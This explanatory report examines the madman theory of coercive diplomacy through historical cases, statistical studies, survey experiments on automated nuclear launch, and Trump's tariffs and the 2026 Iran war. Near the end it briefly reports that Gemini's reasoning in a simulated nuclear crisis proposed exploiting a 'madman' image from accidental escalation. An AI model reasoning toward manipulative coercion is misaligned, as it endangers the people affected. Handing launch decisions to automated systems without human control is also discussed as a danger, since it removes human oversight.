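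British officials also believed, or at least hoped, that this obsession had a limit. Hitler assured Chamberlain that the Sudetenland was his last territorial ambition in Europe and that he did not want people of other races in the Reich. Lord Halifax, the foreign secretary, had written that March that Hitler's racial ambitions need not grow into "international power lust". The British therefore saw Hitler as having extreme preferences on one issue, which is the most useful kind of madness in McManus's typology. Britain and France gave way, and Germany took the region without a war.

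Chamberlain may have exaggerated his trust in Hitler to win his colleagues' approval. But if he did, he evidently thought they would concede only if they believed Hitler's aims were limited. It is less clear how much Hitler's perceived madness contributed. The British greatly feared German military power, and a calm German leader with the same forces and demand might have got the same terms.

Hitler broke his assurance in less than six months. In March 1939 German troops occupied Prague, which had few German inhabitants, and before the end of the month Britain had promised to defend Poland. Hitler's threats were as believable as before, but the British no longer thought a concession would satisfy him.

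In November 1958, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev issued an ultimatum over Berlin, threatening to sign a treaty with East Germany that would end American, British and French military access to West Berlin within six months. Western officials saw him as excitable rather than fanatical. John Foster Dulles had told the National Security Council in 1956 that Khrushchev was "obviously intoxicated much of the time" and capable of acting without calculating the consequences. But the British ambassador in Moscow, Patrick Reilly, called him "a normal human being, with a normal family life", and noted that he had lost a son in the Second World War. Officials feared that Khrushchev might lose his temper if the West defied him, but hardly anyone expected him to attack on a whim.

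The British and the Americans responded differently to this fear. Harold Macmillan's government wanted to recognise East Germany and negotiate a new agreement on access to Berlin. President Eisenhower regretted that the United States had committed itself so heavily to the city, but he thought retreating would gravely damage America's international position, and he accepted the risk of war. Khrushchev dropped the ultimatum in September 1959. McManus concludes that a leader who might lose control when provoked can frighten only less determined opponents. Geography may also help explain the different responses, since Britain was much closer to Soviet bombers and missiles.

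Khrushchev's outbursts also became less convincing with repetition. By March 1959 a State Department report argued that his mood swings were strategic. Nixon, then vice president, visited Moscow in July and decided that the volatility was feigned. Ten years later Nixon tried a similar act on Khrushchev's successors. McManus cites work on the Berlin crisis by Seanon Wong, who found that anger can affect bargaining when it comes from a usually stoic leader. A leader who rages constantly gives opponents little reason to treat any one outburst as a warning.

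### Saddam Hussein and Qaddafi

Britain's Defence Intelligence Staff profiled Saddam Hussein in November 2002, four months before the invasion of Iraq. Its analysts called him "a judicious political calculator, who is by no means irrational", but they also thought he had a distorted sense of costs and benefits, a taste for risk and a constant desire for more power. They said he emulated Nebuchadnezzar and Saladin, who had both captured Jerusalem. George W. Bush called him a madman and doubted that anyone could keep him "in a box".

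McManus calls this a reputation for extreme preferences on everything, and it left Saddam with little to offer. A leader who would always want more would naturally seek weapons of mass destruction, and threats might not stop him from using them. In late 2002 Saddam met a central American demand by letting weapons inspectors return. Inspections could resolve questions about his weapons but not the Bush administration's fears about his ambitions, and the United States invaded anyway.

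McManus also compares Bush's view of Saddam with that of his predecessor, Bill Clinton. Intelligence analysts under Clinton judged that Saddam cared most about his regime's survival and noted that threats had deterred him before. Clinton, who thought Saddam responded to pressure, chose to contain him. The two presidents faced the same man but disagreed about how far his ambitions went, which makes this the most informative comparison in the four cases. But the attacks of September 11, 2001, came between the two policies. Much of the evidence about Bush's officials also comes from memoirs they wrote after the invasion had failed to turn up the weapons. By then they had reason to stress Saddam's character, so the British profile and the State Department reports written before the war are better evidence.

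American officials thought Muammar al-Qaddafi of Libya was generally unpredictable. Ronald Reagan called him "flaky" and "the mad dog of the Middle East". Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defence secretary, passed on a rumour that an incurable venereal disease gave Qaddafi bouts of madness, and the CIA judged him "not controllable". In 1986, after a bombing at a Berlin discotheque, American aircraft struck targets in Libya, including a barracks that contained Qaddafi's home. The White House had prepared a statement in case he died, which called his death "a fortunate by-product of our act of self-defense".

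McManus argues that the Reagan administration wanted to kill Qaddafi because it did not think it could influence him. Reagan, however, said in public that the strike would give Qaddafi "incentives and reasons to alter his criminal behavior", which would make sense only if Qaddafi responded to incentives. McManus discounts this explanation because the officials' memoirs show no serious discussion of how Qaddafi would react. The belief that nobody could influence Qaddafi nearly got him killed, but it was probably wrong, because he renounced terrorism and forbidden weapons in the early 2000s.

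The four outcomes match McManus's predictions, but they also match the balance of military power. Hitler and Khrushchev could inflict terrible losses on their opponents, whereas Saddam and Qaddafi were far weaker than the United States. McManus replies that the fear of Saddam growing stronger was a motive for attacking him, and that Washington would have tolerated more provocations from either man if it had not seen each provocation as part of a pattern. This is plausible, but the cases also differ in how the confrontations began. Hitler and Khrushchev made demands and backed them with threats, while Saddam and Qaddafi expelled inspectors and sponsored terrorism, then tried to deter a response. McManus calls the case studies a "plausibility probe", and they are too few and too different from one another to be much more than that.

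### Nuclear threats that failed

In *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy* (2017), Sechser and Fuhrmann tested whether nuclear weapons make states better at coercion, as they should if military power explains who wins concessions. They used 210 episodes between 1918 and 2001 in which one state demanded a change from another and threatened force if it refused. A threat succeeded if the target complied without the threatener using military force. Nuclear-armed states succeeded 20 percent of the time and other states 32 percent, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*. Even having nuclear weapons when the target had none made no statistical difference.

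*Standoffs*, the chapter that sets out this test, gives three reasons. States often make compellent threats to gain territory or free captives, and a nuclear weapon can destroy these things but not seize them. A nuclear attack would also bring sanctions, isolation and new enemies. Finally, the state making the threat rarely has its survival at stake, so it seldom wants anything badly enough to accept those consequences. Britain's nuclear weapons did not help it make Egypt reopen the Suez Canal peacefully in 1956, and China's did not help it get Vietnam out of Cambodia in 1979.

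Ellsberg and Schelling had seen the same lack of credibility, and a reputation for madness was one proposed remedy. Sechser and Fuhrmann therefore also studied 19 crises in which leaders used nuclear threats, vague or explicit, to demand concessions. Brinkmanship requires leaders to fear losing control of events. In almost all of the 19 crises, leaders expressed little or no fear of this. Sechser and Fuhrmann suggest that people in authority are prone to an "illusion of control" and so overestimate their ability to prevent an accidental war. Khrushchev warned Kennedy in 1962 about a knot of war that might become too tight to untie, but Sechser and Fuhrmann consider this a rare exception.

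The Soviet ambassador cabled Moscow about Nixon's "growing emotionalism and lack of balance" over Vietnam. He may therefore have believed part of Nixon's act, although he also praised the administration's deliberateness. Moscow still did not make the concessions Nixon wanted.

Other scholars dispute the general finding about nuclear weapons. Good Authority's *Why nuclear superiority matters for compellence* reports a reanalysis of the same threats, which found that the nuclear balance between the two sides is fundamental to whether compellence works. As a fairer baseline, it reports that states without nuclear weapons have succeeded in 16 of 69 attempts (23 percent) since 1945, so most of the gap between 20 and 32 percent comes from threats made before nuclear weapons existed. Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, put the success rate of nuclear compellence at 30 percent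 and argue that a large advantage in the ability to inflict nuclear damage should help. Even these more favourable accounts attribute success to the weapons rather than to any belief that the leader is mad.

Vladimir Putin's threats over Ukraine are too recent for these data. When he invaded in February 2022, he warned that outsiders who interfered would face consequences they had never seen in their history, and he put Russia's nuclear forces on special alert. That September he said he was not bluffing. NATO governments refused to send troops or enforce a no-fly zone, and Washington held back some weapons for months, so the threats probably had some deterrent effect. But they did not make Ukraine surrender or stop its Western supporters from arming it, and those supporters eventually sent tanks, F-16 fighters and long-range missiles. In November 2024 Putin loosened Russia's stated conditions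 for using nuclear weapons and fired a new nuclear-capable missile, the Oreshnik, at the city of Dnipro. He fired another at western Ukraine in January 2026, a few weeks after European Union leaders agreed to lend Ukraine 90 billion euros. Some Western politicians questioned Putin's grip on reality, and Donald Trump wrote in May 2025 that he had gone "absolutely CRAZY". But fear of a direct war with a nuclear power is enough to explain NATO's restraint, whether or not its leaders thought Putin was irrational.

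### Measuring reputations for madness

McManus's study, which appeared online in December 2019, was the first large statistical test of the madman theory. It compared leaders by their reputations, whereas Sechser and Fuhrmann compared states by their weapons. No archive records what every government thinks of every foreign leader, so McManus used press coverage as a substitute. She searched news reports for descriptions of leaders as "crazy", "insane" or "irrational", and gave each leader a yearly score based on how often such descriptions appeared. Her analysis covers 1986 to 2010.

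Most leaders scored zero. Of those who scored above zero, McManus classed the top 15 percent as having strong reputations for madness and the rest as having slight ones. She chose that cutoff because scores begin to climb steeply at about that point. The table gives her results for some of the better-known leaders.

| Leader | Total score | Years with a strong reputation | Years with a slight reputation |
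|---|---|---|---|
| Saddam Hussein, Iraq | 11.9 | 6 | 4 |
| Robert Mugabe, Zimbabwe | 10.9 | 6 | 7 |
| Abdalá Bucaram, Ecuador | 6.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, Iran | 5.5 | 3 | 3 |
| Kim Jong-il, North Korea | 5.4 | 3 | 6 |
| Muammar al-Qaddafi, Libya | 4.3 | 2 | 6 |
| Thabo Mbeki, South Africa | 2.6 | 1 | 6 |
| George W. Bush, United States | 1.3 | 0 | 8 |
| Tony Blair, United Kingdom | 0.8 | 0 | 9 |

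McManus first looked at general deterrence, meaning whether a leader's reputation discourages other states from starting trouble. She measured this by militarized disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. She found that perceived madness harms general deterrence, contrary to the madman theory, which predicts that states will avoid provoking a leader who might do anything.

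She then looked at crisis bargaining, which takes place once a dispute has begun. She counted a challenge as successful if the target did not respond with a threat or military action of its own. By this measure, a reputation for madness was sometimes a handicap.

She found, though, that such a reputation may help under certain conditions. Military strength is plausibly one of them, given Ellsberg's arithmetic. A weak state is also easier for its opponent to attack.

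McManus concludes that the harm comes from the commitment problem. The results fit this explanation, but they don't test her distinction between types of madness, because a count of the word "crazy" can't separate a leader obsessed with one province from one who wants everything.

### Doubts about the statistics

English-language and Western journalists are more likely to call a leader mad if that leader defies the United States, and such leaders also get into more disputes with powerful countries. This bias could create a correlation between a reputation for madness and conflict even if the reputation had no effect. McManus tried to limit the problem by controlling for how closely each country voted with the United States at the United Nations, and by producing a second set of scores without American sources. However, British and other Western reports may share much of the same outlook.

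Some high scores also have little to do with war. Bucaram, who has the highest score for any single year, was president of Ecuador for about six months, had nicknamed himself "El Loco" (the madman), and lost office when Congress declared him mentally unfit. Mbeki's score probably owes a lot to his doubts about whether HIV causes AIDS. Foreign governments had no reason to think that either man was more likely to attack them. Such errors would normally weaken a statistical relationship rather than create one, so they don't explain the harm to deterrence. They matter more for leaders with slight reputations for madness, such as Bush and Blair, because critics who called these two crazy often meant that they disagreed with them. Any bargaining advantage associated with a slight reputation might partly come from being an assertive leader with many critics.

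Reverse causation is a more serious problem for the deterrence result. McManus found that leaders who had recently started disputes were more likely to acquire a reputation for madness, so their victims might retaliate because of those disputes rather than the reputation. She adjusted for each leader's recent record of starting disputes, which addresses part of the problem but does not account for insults that come before an attack. A government preparing to use force has good reason to call its target a madman, and journalists will report the description, so the decision to attack can produce the reputation.

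Saddam has the highest total score, and the United States and Britain clashed with his forces repeatedly between the Gulf War of 1991 and the invasion of 2003. Because so few leaders have strong reputations for madness, a handful of long confrontations like these can weigh heavily in the results. The figures are stronger evidence that such a reputation did not deter attacks than that it caused them.

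The scores also record what people believed about a leader, whether or not the leader was pretending. That suits a theory about beliefs, but it leaves out leaders who tried to look mad and failed. Journalists would not necessarily have heard of Nixon's private hints to Moscow, for example. A leader deciding whether to try the strategy has to consider the chance that nobody will believe the act, which the scores don't measure.

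The finding about crisis bargaining is less robust than the one about deterrence, since the handicap did not appear consistently. Leaders also choose which challenges to make. If a leader with a reputation for madness makes challenges that others would avoid, targets might resist more often because the demands are worse.

Her measure of success also has a problem. *Standoffs* reports that barely 10 percent of the cases in the standard data set of militarized disputes contain a coercive threat. Many are border clashes or quarrels over trespassing fishing boats. A government that does not respond to an incident at sea may have thought it trivial rather than conceded anything.

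Explicit threats avoid this problem, but there are far fewer of them, and most leaders have no reputation for madness. Suppose that leaders with such reputations had made five threats, each with a 23 percent chance of success, the rate for states without nuclear weapons since 1945. The chance that all five would fail is about one in four, so even five failures would prove little.

### Nonaggression pacts

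Besides concessions in a crisis, a frightening leader might obtain a nonaggression pact, which is a written promise by both sides not to use force against each other. Such a pact is an attempt to formalize the unspoken assurance behind a threat. A study in the journal *Foreign Policy Analysis* used McManus's scores to test whether states are more likely to sign these pacts with leaders who have a reputation for madness.

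The study covered pairs of countries from 1986 to 2010. The estimated chance that two countries would join a pact in a given year was about 0.2 percent if neither leader had a reputation for madness, about 0.3 percent if one had a slight reputation, and about 1 percent if one had a strong reputation. The effect of a strong reputation was smaller when the countries were farther apart or when the weaker country had more military allies to protect it. This pattern suggests that countries sign because they feel vulnerable.

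The leaders may want a pact because it breaks their diplomatic isolation and suggests that they are dangerous only on certain issues. A reputation for madness might then be useful, since it leads neighbours to negotiate. But the leader has to make a promise too, and the study did not measure whether the neighbours gave up anything else. Leaders with strong reputations were also more likely to sign defence and consultation treaties, so they may just have made more treaties of all kinds. The result still held when the study counted only nonaggression pacts with no other military obligations.

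The treaties are hard to classify. *Non-Aggression Pacts* argues that scholars often mix nonaggression pacts with friendship treaties, and that true nonaggression pacts largely belong to one historical period. The *Foreign Policy Analysis* study counted any treaty with a promise not to use force, so some of its pacts may have been routine diplomacy rather than a response to fear.

A pact with such a leader has sometimes given a country more time, but not lasting safety. Poland signed one with Hitler in 1934, and he invaded in 1939. Saudi Arabia signed one with Saddam in 1989. The following year he invaded Kuwait, and Saudi Arabia joined the coalition that fought him.

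## Experiments on perceived madness and automated threats

McManus's news-based scores could not show whether a reputation for madness leads to conflict or conflict leads to the reputation. Survey experiments avoid this problem. Researchers write a short account of a crisis, vary one detail, such as the leader's temperament, and randomly assign each reader one version. If readers of one version are clearly more likely to believe the leader's threat, the changed detail is almost certainly the reason. Cebul and colleagues point out that data on past crises may reveal little about why one side gave way, whereas in an experiment researchers can ask people directly what they believe.

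The disadvantage is a lack of realism, since the people answering risk nothing and most are ordinary citizens.

### Gains abroad and losses at home

Joshua Schwartz, a political scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, has produced some of the most favourable evidence for the madman theory. In *Madman or Mad Genius?* (2023), he concluded from five survey experiments that seeming mad brings "limited advantages in coercive bargaining" with foreign adversaries but significant costs at home. He considers this clearer support for the theory than most earlier studies had found, which is a modest claim because recent research had mostly concluded that the theory does not work.

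In Responsible Statecraft's *The hidden costs of Trump's 'madman' approach to tariffs*, Schwartz draws on his surveys of the American public to argue that a leader who seems mad is likely to lose approval at home because voters value competence. Alexander Hamilton attacked President John Adams, a member of his own party, for "great and intrinsic defects in his character". Nixon said in the Oval Office in 1973 that the country would never have a madman as president because its system throws such people out about every four years. Schwartz thinks this is a key reason Nixon hid his own madman strategy from the American public.

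Disapproval at home can undo the gain abroad, because a foreign government has to judge whether the leader can carry out the threat as well as whether the leader wants to. The target in the earlier arithmetic would lose 40 by conceding and 100 in a war. If it trusts the leader to leave it alone once it complies, it concedes when it thinks an attack after refusal is more than 40 percent likely. If seeming mad raises the chance that the leader would order an attack from 30 to 50 percent, the target should now concede. But if it thinks there is a 30 percent chance that opposition at home would stop the attack, its estimate of the chance of an attack falls to 35 percent, and it refuses.

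Domestic opposition should weaken a threat more when the threatened action takes longer to carry out. A trade war or a ground invasion needs months of public tolerance. In 2025, Trump paused his new tariffs for 90 days after voters and businesses reacted badly, before any country had struck a deal. A missile launch takes minutes, and disapproval afterwards cannot reverse it. Opposition should therefore weaken a nuclear threat less than an economic one, although a leader who expects to lose office over a nuclear attack may still hold back.

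In principle, domestic opposition could even help a mad leader by making the assurance that compliance will prevent an attack more believable. If a leader would attack with 90 percent probability whatever the target did, the target would have no reason to comply. But if domestic opponents would stop 10 percent of attacks on a defiant country and 80 percent of attacks on a compliant one, the probability of attack would be 81 percent after refusal and 18 percent after compliance, so the target would do better to concede. This requires a public that tolerates attacks only on defiant countries, and institutions strong enough to enforce that distinction.

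Surveys of Americans also cannot show how much a reputation for madness hurts a dictator at home. Kim Jong Un does not face voters, and researchers cannot survey the officials who might remove him. If domestic backlash is the main weakness of the strategy, it should work better for him than for an American president.

### When a believable threat invites an attack

McManus has also used a survey and survey experiments, and her conclusions are less favourable to the theory than Schwartz's. She finds that perceived madness makes a leader's threats more credible but worsens the commitment problem, especially when the reputation for madness is very strong. A leader who seems slightly mad may therefore do better than one who seems completely mad.

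Schelling argued that apparent irrationality also protects a leader from other people's threats. Campbell-Seremetis (2020), in *Fanatics, Fools, and Madmen*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of Chicago, argues instead that leaders who seem mad are more likely to face threats or force and get worse results from negotiations. The dissertation includes survey experiments on what kind of diplomacy the public prefers, one set in a hypothetical dispute and another in the nuclear crisis between the United States and North Korea.

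The North Korean setting is closer to a real danger than an invented country would be, but it makes the experiment harder to control because many respondents already have an opinion of Kim that a few paragraphs may not change.

Schwartz's and Campbell-Seremetis's conclusions can both be true. A person may find a mad leader's threat believable and support attacking that leader for that reason, much as McMaster's doubts about Kim strengthened the case for a preventive strike in 2017. Researchers who ask only whether people believe a threat would count this reaction as a success for the madman theory. To find out whether the threat worked, they also have to ask how people want to respond and include a first strike among the possible answers.

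Campbell-Seremetis also objects to treating madness as something a leader either has or lacks. If a questionnaire merely calls a leader crazy, one respondent may imagine a fanatic who wants a single province and another someone who might attack at random. McManus's typology predicts opposite results for these two leaders, so averaging the answers could hide both effects.

Looking rational may even make threats more believable. Kenealy, Ollerenshaw and Lee (2023), in *Observable Bounds of Rationality and Credibility in International Relations*, ran a pilot conjoint experiment, in which respondents judge profiles with randomly combined traits. The results suggested that leaders who seem reasoned and methodical are more credible, perhaps because respondents assume that such leaders have already worked out the consequences of a threat and accepted them. This need not contradict Schwartz, since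 most threats are not suicidal and careful planning makes an ordinary threat more convincing. Madness should help mainly with threats that no careful planner would carry out.

### Angry and inconsistent negotiators

Psychologists have studied a milder version of the same tactic in laboratory negotiations. In *Expressing Anger in Conflict* (2007), Gerben van Kleef and Stéphane Côté found that the effect of anger depended on the power of the person facing it. Negotiators in a weak position conceded more to an angry opponent, while those in a strong position were able to retaliate and tended to do so when they considered the anger inappropriate. The pattern resembles the Berlin crisis of 1958 and 1959, when Khrushchev's temper made the British government more willing to negotiate than Eisenhower was.

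Marwan Sinaceur and colleagues tested how emotional inconsistency affects negotiation in *The Advantages of Being Unpredictable* (2013). In one experiment, pairs of people negotiated face to face, and one member of each pair either stayed angry or alternated between anger and happiness. In another, participants received angry or happy messages from a simulated opponent. In the last, they read about a negotiator who was either angry throughout or switched between anger and disappointment. In all three, people conceded more to the inconsistent negotiator than to one who showed a single emotion. The best explanation for the results was that inconsistency made people feel less in control of the outcome.

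These findings support unpredictability, the kind of perceived madness that McManus expects to do the most harm when it is general. The difference probably comes from the setting. The rules of a laboratory exercise prevent a moody negotiator from attacking someone who has just accepted a deal, so participants have to consider only what they might lose by refusing. An unpredictable head of state cannot give that assurance. In war, a feeling of lost control might lead a government to give way, or to attack before it loses control altogether.

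### Giving the launch decision to a machine

A leader who has trouble seeming mad could try to make a suicidal threat believable by giving up control over whether to carry it out. In the game of chicken, a driver does this by throwing away the steering wheel. The nuclear equivalent is an automated launch system, which would fire once its sensors detected that the opponent had crossed a stated line.

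Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, tested whether an automated nuclear launch system would make a threat more credible. They argue that earlier ways of raising the nuclear risk, such as putting forces on alert, delegating launch authority to junior commanders or staking a government's reputation on a public warning, still require a person to decide to launch. A computer takes the consequences into account only if it has been programmed to. In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, the title character makes the same argument for a doomsday machine that nobody can switch off, which he calls "completely credible, and convincing".

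The Soviet Union built a similar system, known as Dead Hand or Perimeter, during the Cold War. Once switched on, it monitored radiation, seismic and air pressure sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and had also lost contact with the leadership, it passed launch authority to a lower-ranking official in a protected bunker, who made the final decision. In 2019, two American writers, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, proposed that the United States might need its own automated system to guarantee retaliation after a surprise attack. Schwartz and Horowitz were more interested in whether an aggressor could use automation to win territory.

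The scenario is set in 2030. Russia, still under Putin, has invaded Estonia, which Britain and the rest of NATO have promised to defend. Every respondent first read an ambiguous threat, in which Putin warns NATO not to attack Russian forces in Estonia with missiles or strike aircraft but does not mention nuclear weapons. Respondents then read a more explicit version, in which Putin says that if NATO does either, Russia will immediately launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries. In one form of this threat, humans keep control of the launch. In the other, Russia's artificial intelligence systems would launch automatically when its early-warning systems detected the attack, and British and American intelligence agencies confirm that the automated system is on.

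Schwartz and Horowitz ran the experiment three times and registered their predictions in advance. In the first survey of the British public, each respondent read one of the two explicit threats and was told outright that either Putin or a computer would make the final decision. The second public survey was a harder test because it left out that statement, since a real system might include a human override. The third survey used the second survey's wording on Members of Parliament (MPs), who each read both explicit threats in random order.

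The table shows what automation added to an explicit nuclear threat.

| | First public survey | Second public survey | MPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | September 2023 | February 2024 | October 2024 |
| Respondents | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Perceived chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons if NATO crossed the line | Up 12.3 percentage points | Significantly higher | Up 0.6 points, not significant |
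| Willingness to cross the line | Significantly lower | Lower, but not significantly | About 9 points lower |
| Perceived chance of a launch by mistake | Up 13 points | Significantly higher | Up 1.6 points, not significant |

Explicit threats also had more effect than ambiguous ones. In the first survey, 35 percent of respondents thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO defied the ambiguous threat, and 56 percent thought so after an explicit one. Support for using missiles and aircraft to defend Estonia fell from 54 to 45 percent. The wording had less effect on the MPs, who on average put the chance of nuclear use at 34 percent after the ambiguous threat and at about 39 percent after either explicit one.

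Schwartz and Horowitz expected explicit threats to be more believable partly because of audience costs. They cite earlier experiments in which Americans punished a president for failing to carry out an explicit nuclear threat but not a vague one. Domestic opinion can therefore strengthen a threat as well as weaken it, since voters who dislike a leader for making a mad threat may also dislike the leader for abandoning it.

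### Believing a threat and giving way to it

The simplest account of coercion is that people give way because they believe the threat. Only the first survey, which used the strongest wording, clearly found that automating a threat made people both more likely to believe it and more willing to give way. Twenty percent of respondents strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 10.9 percent for the threat under human control. Even in that survey, greater belief accounted for only about a quarter of the increase in willingness to give way.

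The other two surveys each give partial support. Members of the public in the second survey found the automated threat more believable but were not significantly more willing to give in to it. The MPs were somewhat more willing to give in, although they did not find the threat significantly more believable.

Schwartz and Horowitz suggest two explanations for the MPs' answers. MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, since nobody has experience of such a system or can reason with it in a crisis. If two people both think there is a 40 percent chance of nuclear use, the one less confident in that figure may be more anxious to avoid the risk. Alternatively, MPs may have thought that an unprecedented machine would give them a better excuse to offer voters for backing down. If so, automation would be useful even if no MP thought it raised the danger. The survey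 was not designed to distinguish the two explanations.

The result for MPs matters because they are much closer to real decisions than ordinary respondents are, but a difference of 9 percentage points among 117 MPs amounts to only about ten people. On the full seven-point scale of opposition to defying Putin, the average rose from 2.8 for the threat under human control to 3.0 for the automated one. A government with a secure majority would probably not change its policy over a shift of that size.

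Schwartz and Horowitz note that the fear of accidents may help a threatener engaged in brinkmanship. But they asked about the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon by mistake even if NATO stayed behind the line, which is a danger to a target that complies. In the earlier arithmetic, each additional point of risk after compliance raises the risk needed after refusal by 0.6 points, so a 13-point increase in the chance of an accident would cancel about 8 of the 12.3 points that automation added to the threat in the first survey.

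The threat works better for Putin if Russia would switch the system off as soon as the crisis ended, because NATO could then escape the danger of an accident by ending the confrontation quickly, as in Schelling's account of brinkmanship. If Russia would leave the system running to protect its gains, conceding would reduce that danger much less.

### Visible loss of control

Automation could solve one of the problems that defeated Nixon, whose sensible behaviour at home undermined his attempt to seem mad abroad. A leader with an automated launch system can be openly sane, because the opponent has to believe something about the machine and its orders rather than about the leader's mind. An automated system can also be more predictable than an erratic leader. If it worked perfectly, it would attack whenever the opponent crossed the line and at no other time, which is ideal for a threat.

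But the leader still has to show that they have actually given up control. Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that people would have to design the system and switch it on, and that they might be able to override it. An opponent who suspects a hidden off switch can doubt the threat just as they would an ordinary one. The surveys largely removed this doubt by telling participants that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was on. A real government would have trouble proving this to an enemy without revealing how its nuclear forces work, and the enemy could use that information to disable them.

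A sane leader also has good reason not to switch such a system on, because it could launch by mistake. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported an American nuclear attack. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a computer error and did not pass the warning up the chain of command. An automated launcher would have had no officer to make that judgment. A machine would have little data from which to learn to recognise a nuclear attack, because two nuclear-armed states have never fought a nuclear war. An enemy or a third party might also hack the system. In one scenario from war games that Schwartz and Horowitz cite, between 11 and 21 percent of teams that could exploit a cyber weakness in their opponent's nuclear command chose to launch a nuclear attack.

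Explicit nuclear threats also had political drawbacks. Compared with the ambiguous threat, they made the British public see Russia as more dangerous, support higher military spending and oppose giving up Britain's nuclear weapons. Automation did not significantly increase these reactions, perhaps because the explicit threat had already caused most of the possible alarm. Schwartz and Horowitz observe that these drawbacks take effect slowly, since a larger defence budget takes years to produce more weapons, whereas a concession could come within days. A leader focused on the short term might therefore accept the drawbacks.

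Schwartz and Horowitz warn that governments should prepare for adversaries who may be tempted to automate nuclear weapons, and they suggest international limits. They do not recommend automation themselves. China, France, Britain and the United States have already made policy commitments to restrict the role of AI in nuclear command. The MPs' answers suggest the temptation should be fairly weak, because the people an automated threat would need to frighten did not find it more believable.

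### Why experiments favour the theory more than history does

Schwartz found in experiments that seeming mad gives leaders limited advantages, while McManus found in a statistical study that such a reputation does harm more often than good. One reason for the difference is that survey respondents have nothing at stake. A person who gives way to Putin in a questionnaire loses no territory, abandons no ally and does not have to face the voters, so it is easy either to concede or to defy him. In real crises, fear and pressure from colleagues also affect how people think, and a survey taken at home reproduces neither. Pauly and McDermott, two political scientists who study nuclear brinkmanship, argue that the psychology of individuals and small groups may matter more in such crises than cold reasoning.

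The gap between citizens and officials is probably a smaller problem in most surveys, but nuclear weapons may be an exception. Schwartz and Horowitz cite a review of 162 pairs of experiments that compared how the public and elites reacted to the same information. The effects pointed in the same direction more than 98 percent of the time, and almost 90 percent did not differ in size. But Schwartz and Horowitz found larger gaps on nuclear questions, as have other studies. Public opinion still matters indirectly, since in another study they describe, members of the Israeli parliament were more willing to use military force when the public favoured it.

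Experiments also remove most of the practical difficulties of acting mad. Seitz and Talmadge (2025), in *Why Trump's Madman Act Doesn't Work*, identify three that leaders repeatedly face. Leaders struggle to convince anyone that they are mad, their erratic behaviour makes it hard for opponents to understand what they want, and opponents who see them break promises have no incentive to concede. A questionnaire can remove the first difficulty by describing the leader as mad and the second by stating the demand in a sentence, whereas Nixon overcame neither in 1969. Such an experiment can show that a convincing reputation would be useful, but a leader deciding whether to seek one also needs to know how likely the attempt is to fail.

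A single hypothetical crisis also leaves out the opponent's reply. In November 2024, weeks after the survey of MPs, the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, said that Russia's nuclear rhetoric would not deter British support for Ukraine. Such statements make it harder for the target to back down later, which may make the threat less effective. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that targets consider making them. Real opponents can also learn from one crisis to the next, and in repeated simulations, reputations can form during play. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) had AI models play out nuclear crises, and the reasoning generated by Google's Gemini included the idea that an accidental escalation had given the model a "madman" image it could exploit.

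The third difficulty, reassurance, is the most likely to be missed when an experiment presents a threat in isolation. The experiments by Cebul and colleagues and by McManus take it into account, but the Estonian scenario did not ask respondents whether Putin would threaten Latvia with the same automated system after keeping NATO's missiles and aircraft out of Estonia.

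## Trump's threats in trade disputes and the 2026 Iran war

Trump makes his threats in public, where opponents, voters and traders can read them, and he has said that he wants to be unpredictable. In a foreign policy speech as a candidate in April 2016, he said that the United States must "be more unpredictable". In October 2024 he told The Wall Street Journal's editorial board that he would not need military force to stop China from blockading Taiwan, because its leader, Xi Jinping, respected him and knew he was "crazy". When reporters asked in June 2025 whether he would bomb Iran's nuclear sites, he replied, "I may do it. I may not do it." American aircraft bombed three of the sites a few days later.

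A leader who says he is being unpredictable on purpose gives opponents a reason to suspect that he is pretending. Nixon, by contrast, tried to hide his method. By 2026, Trump's opponents also had many examples of his threats to compare with his actions.

### The 2025 tariffs

In April 2025 Trump announced new tariffs on imports from almost every country. Scott Bessent, his treasury secretary, called the approach "strategic uncertainty", which meant not telling the other side where the United States would end up. Seitz and Talmadge consider this the madman theory under another name. They argue that Trump, like earlier leaders who tried it, had difficulty being believed, being understood and reassuring the other side.

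Trump's threats were hard to believe because he visibly cared about losses. He paused the April tariffs after markets fell and voters objected, the kind of domestic damage that Schwartz describes, and he later acknowledged that the trade war with China could not continue at its current level. People on Wall Street began using the term "TACO", short for "Trump Always Chickens Out". Seitz and Talmadge conclude that he was acquiring a reputation as a reckless president who still cared about losses. An opponent can hold out against such a president until his own threat starts to hurt him.

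Canada's experience illustrates the other two difficulties. Trump justified his tariffs on Canada by citing its low defence spending, fentanyl smuggling and unfair trade, so Canadian officials could not tell which concession would satisfy him. In October 2025 he spoke of "mutual love" between the two countries, then raised tariffs again because Ontario had paid for an advertisement praising free trade. Canada also had little reason to think a deal would last. In his first term Trump had demanded that it renegotiate the North American trade agreement, and he was now reopening the new agreement he had negotiated. Seitz and Talmadge illustrate this problem with Reid Pauly's example of a police officer who shouts, "Stop, though I may decide to shoot anyway."

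Some governments did give way. Seitz and Talmadge attribute Britain's concessions to American economic strength. They expected unpredictability to fail against stronger partners such as China and the European Union. The EU does not fit this prediction well, because in July 2025 it accepted a 15 percent American tariff on most of its exports after Trump had threatened 30 percent. But Europe also relied on the United States for protection and for help to Ukraine, so it had reasons to settle apart from Trump's temperament.

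### The war and the first ultimatums

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, in the opening minutes. *America and Israel against Iran*, an analysis for the Dutch Clingendael Institute (Azizi and van Veen 2026), notes that talks on Iran's nuclear programme had been making progress. This was the second time in eight months that the United States had attacked Iran during negotiations.

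According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *After Trump pauses war, Iranians fly flags of victory, not surrender*, Trump initially demanded Iran's unconditional surrender, the elimination of its nuclear programme and the destruction of its ballistic missiles, and hoped that its government would fall. Iran's rulers therefore had no assurance that complying would save them.

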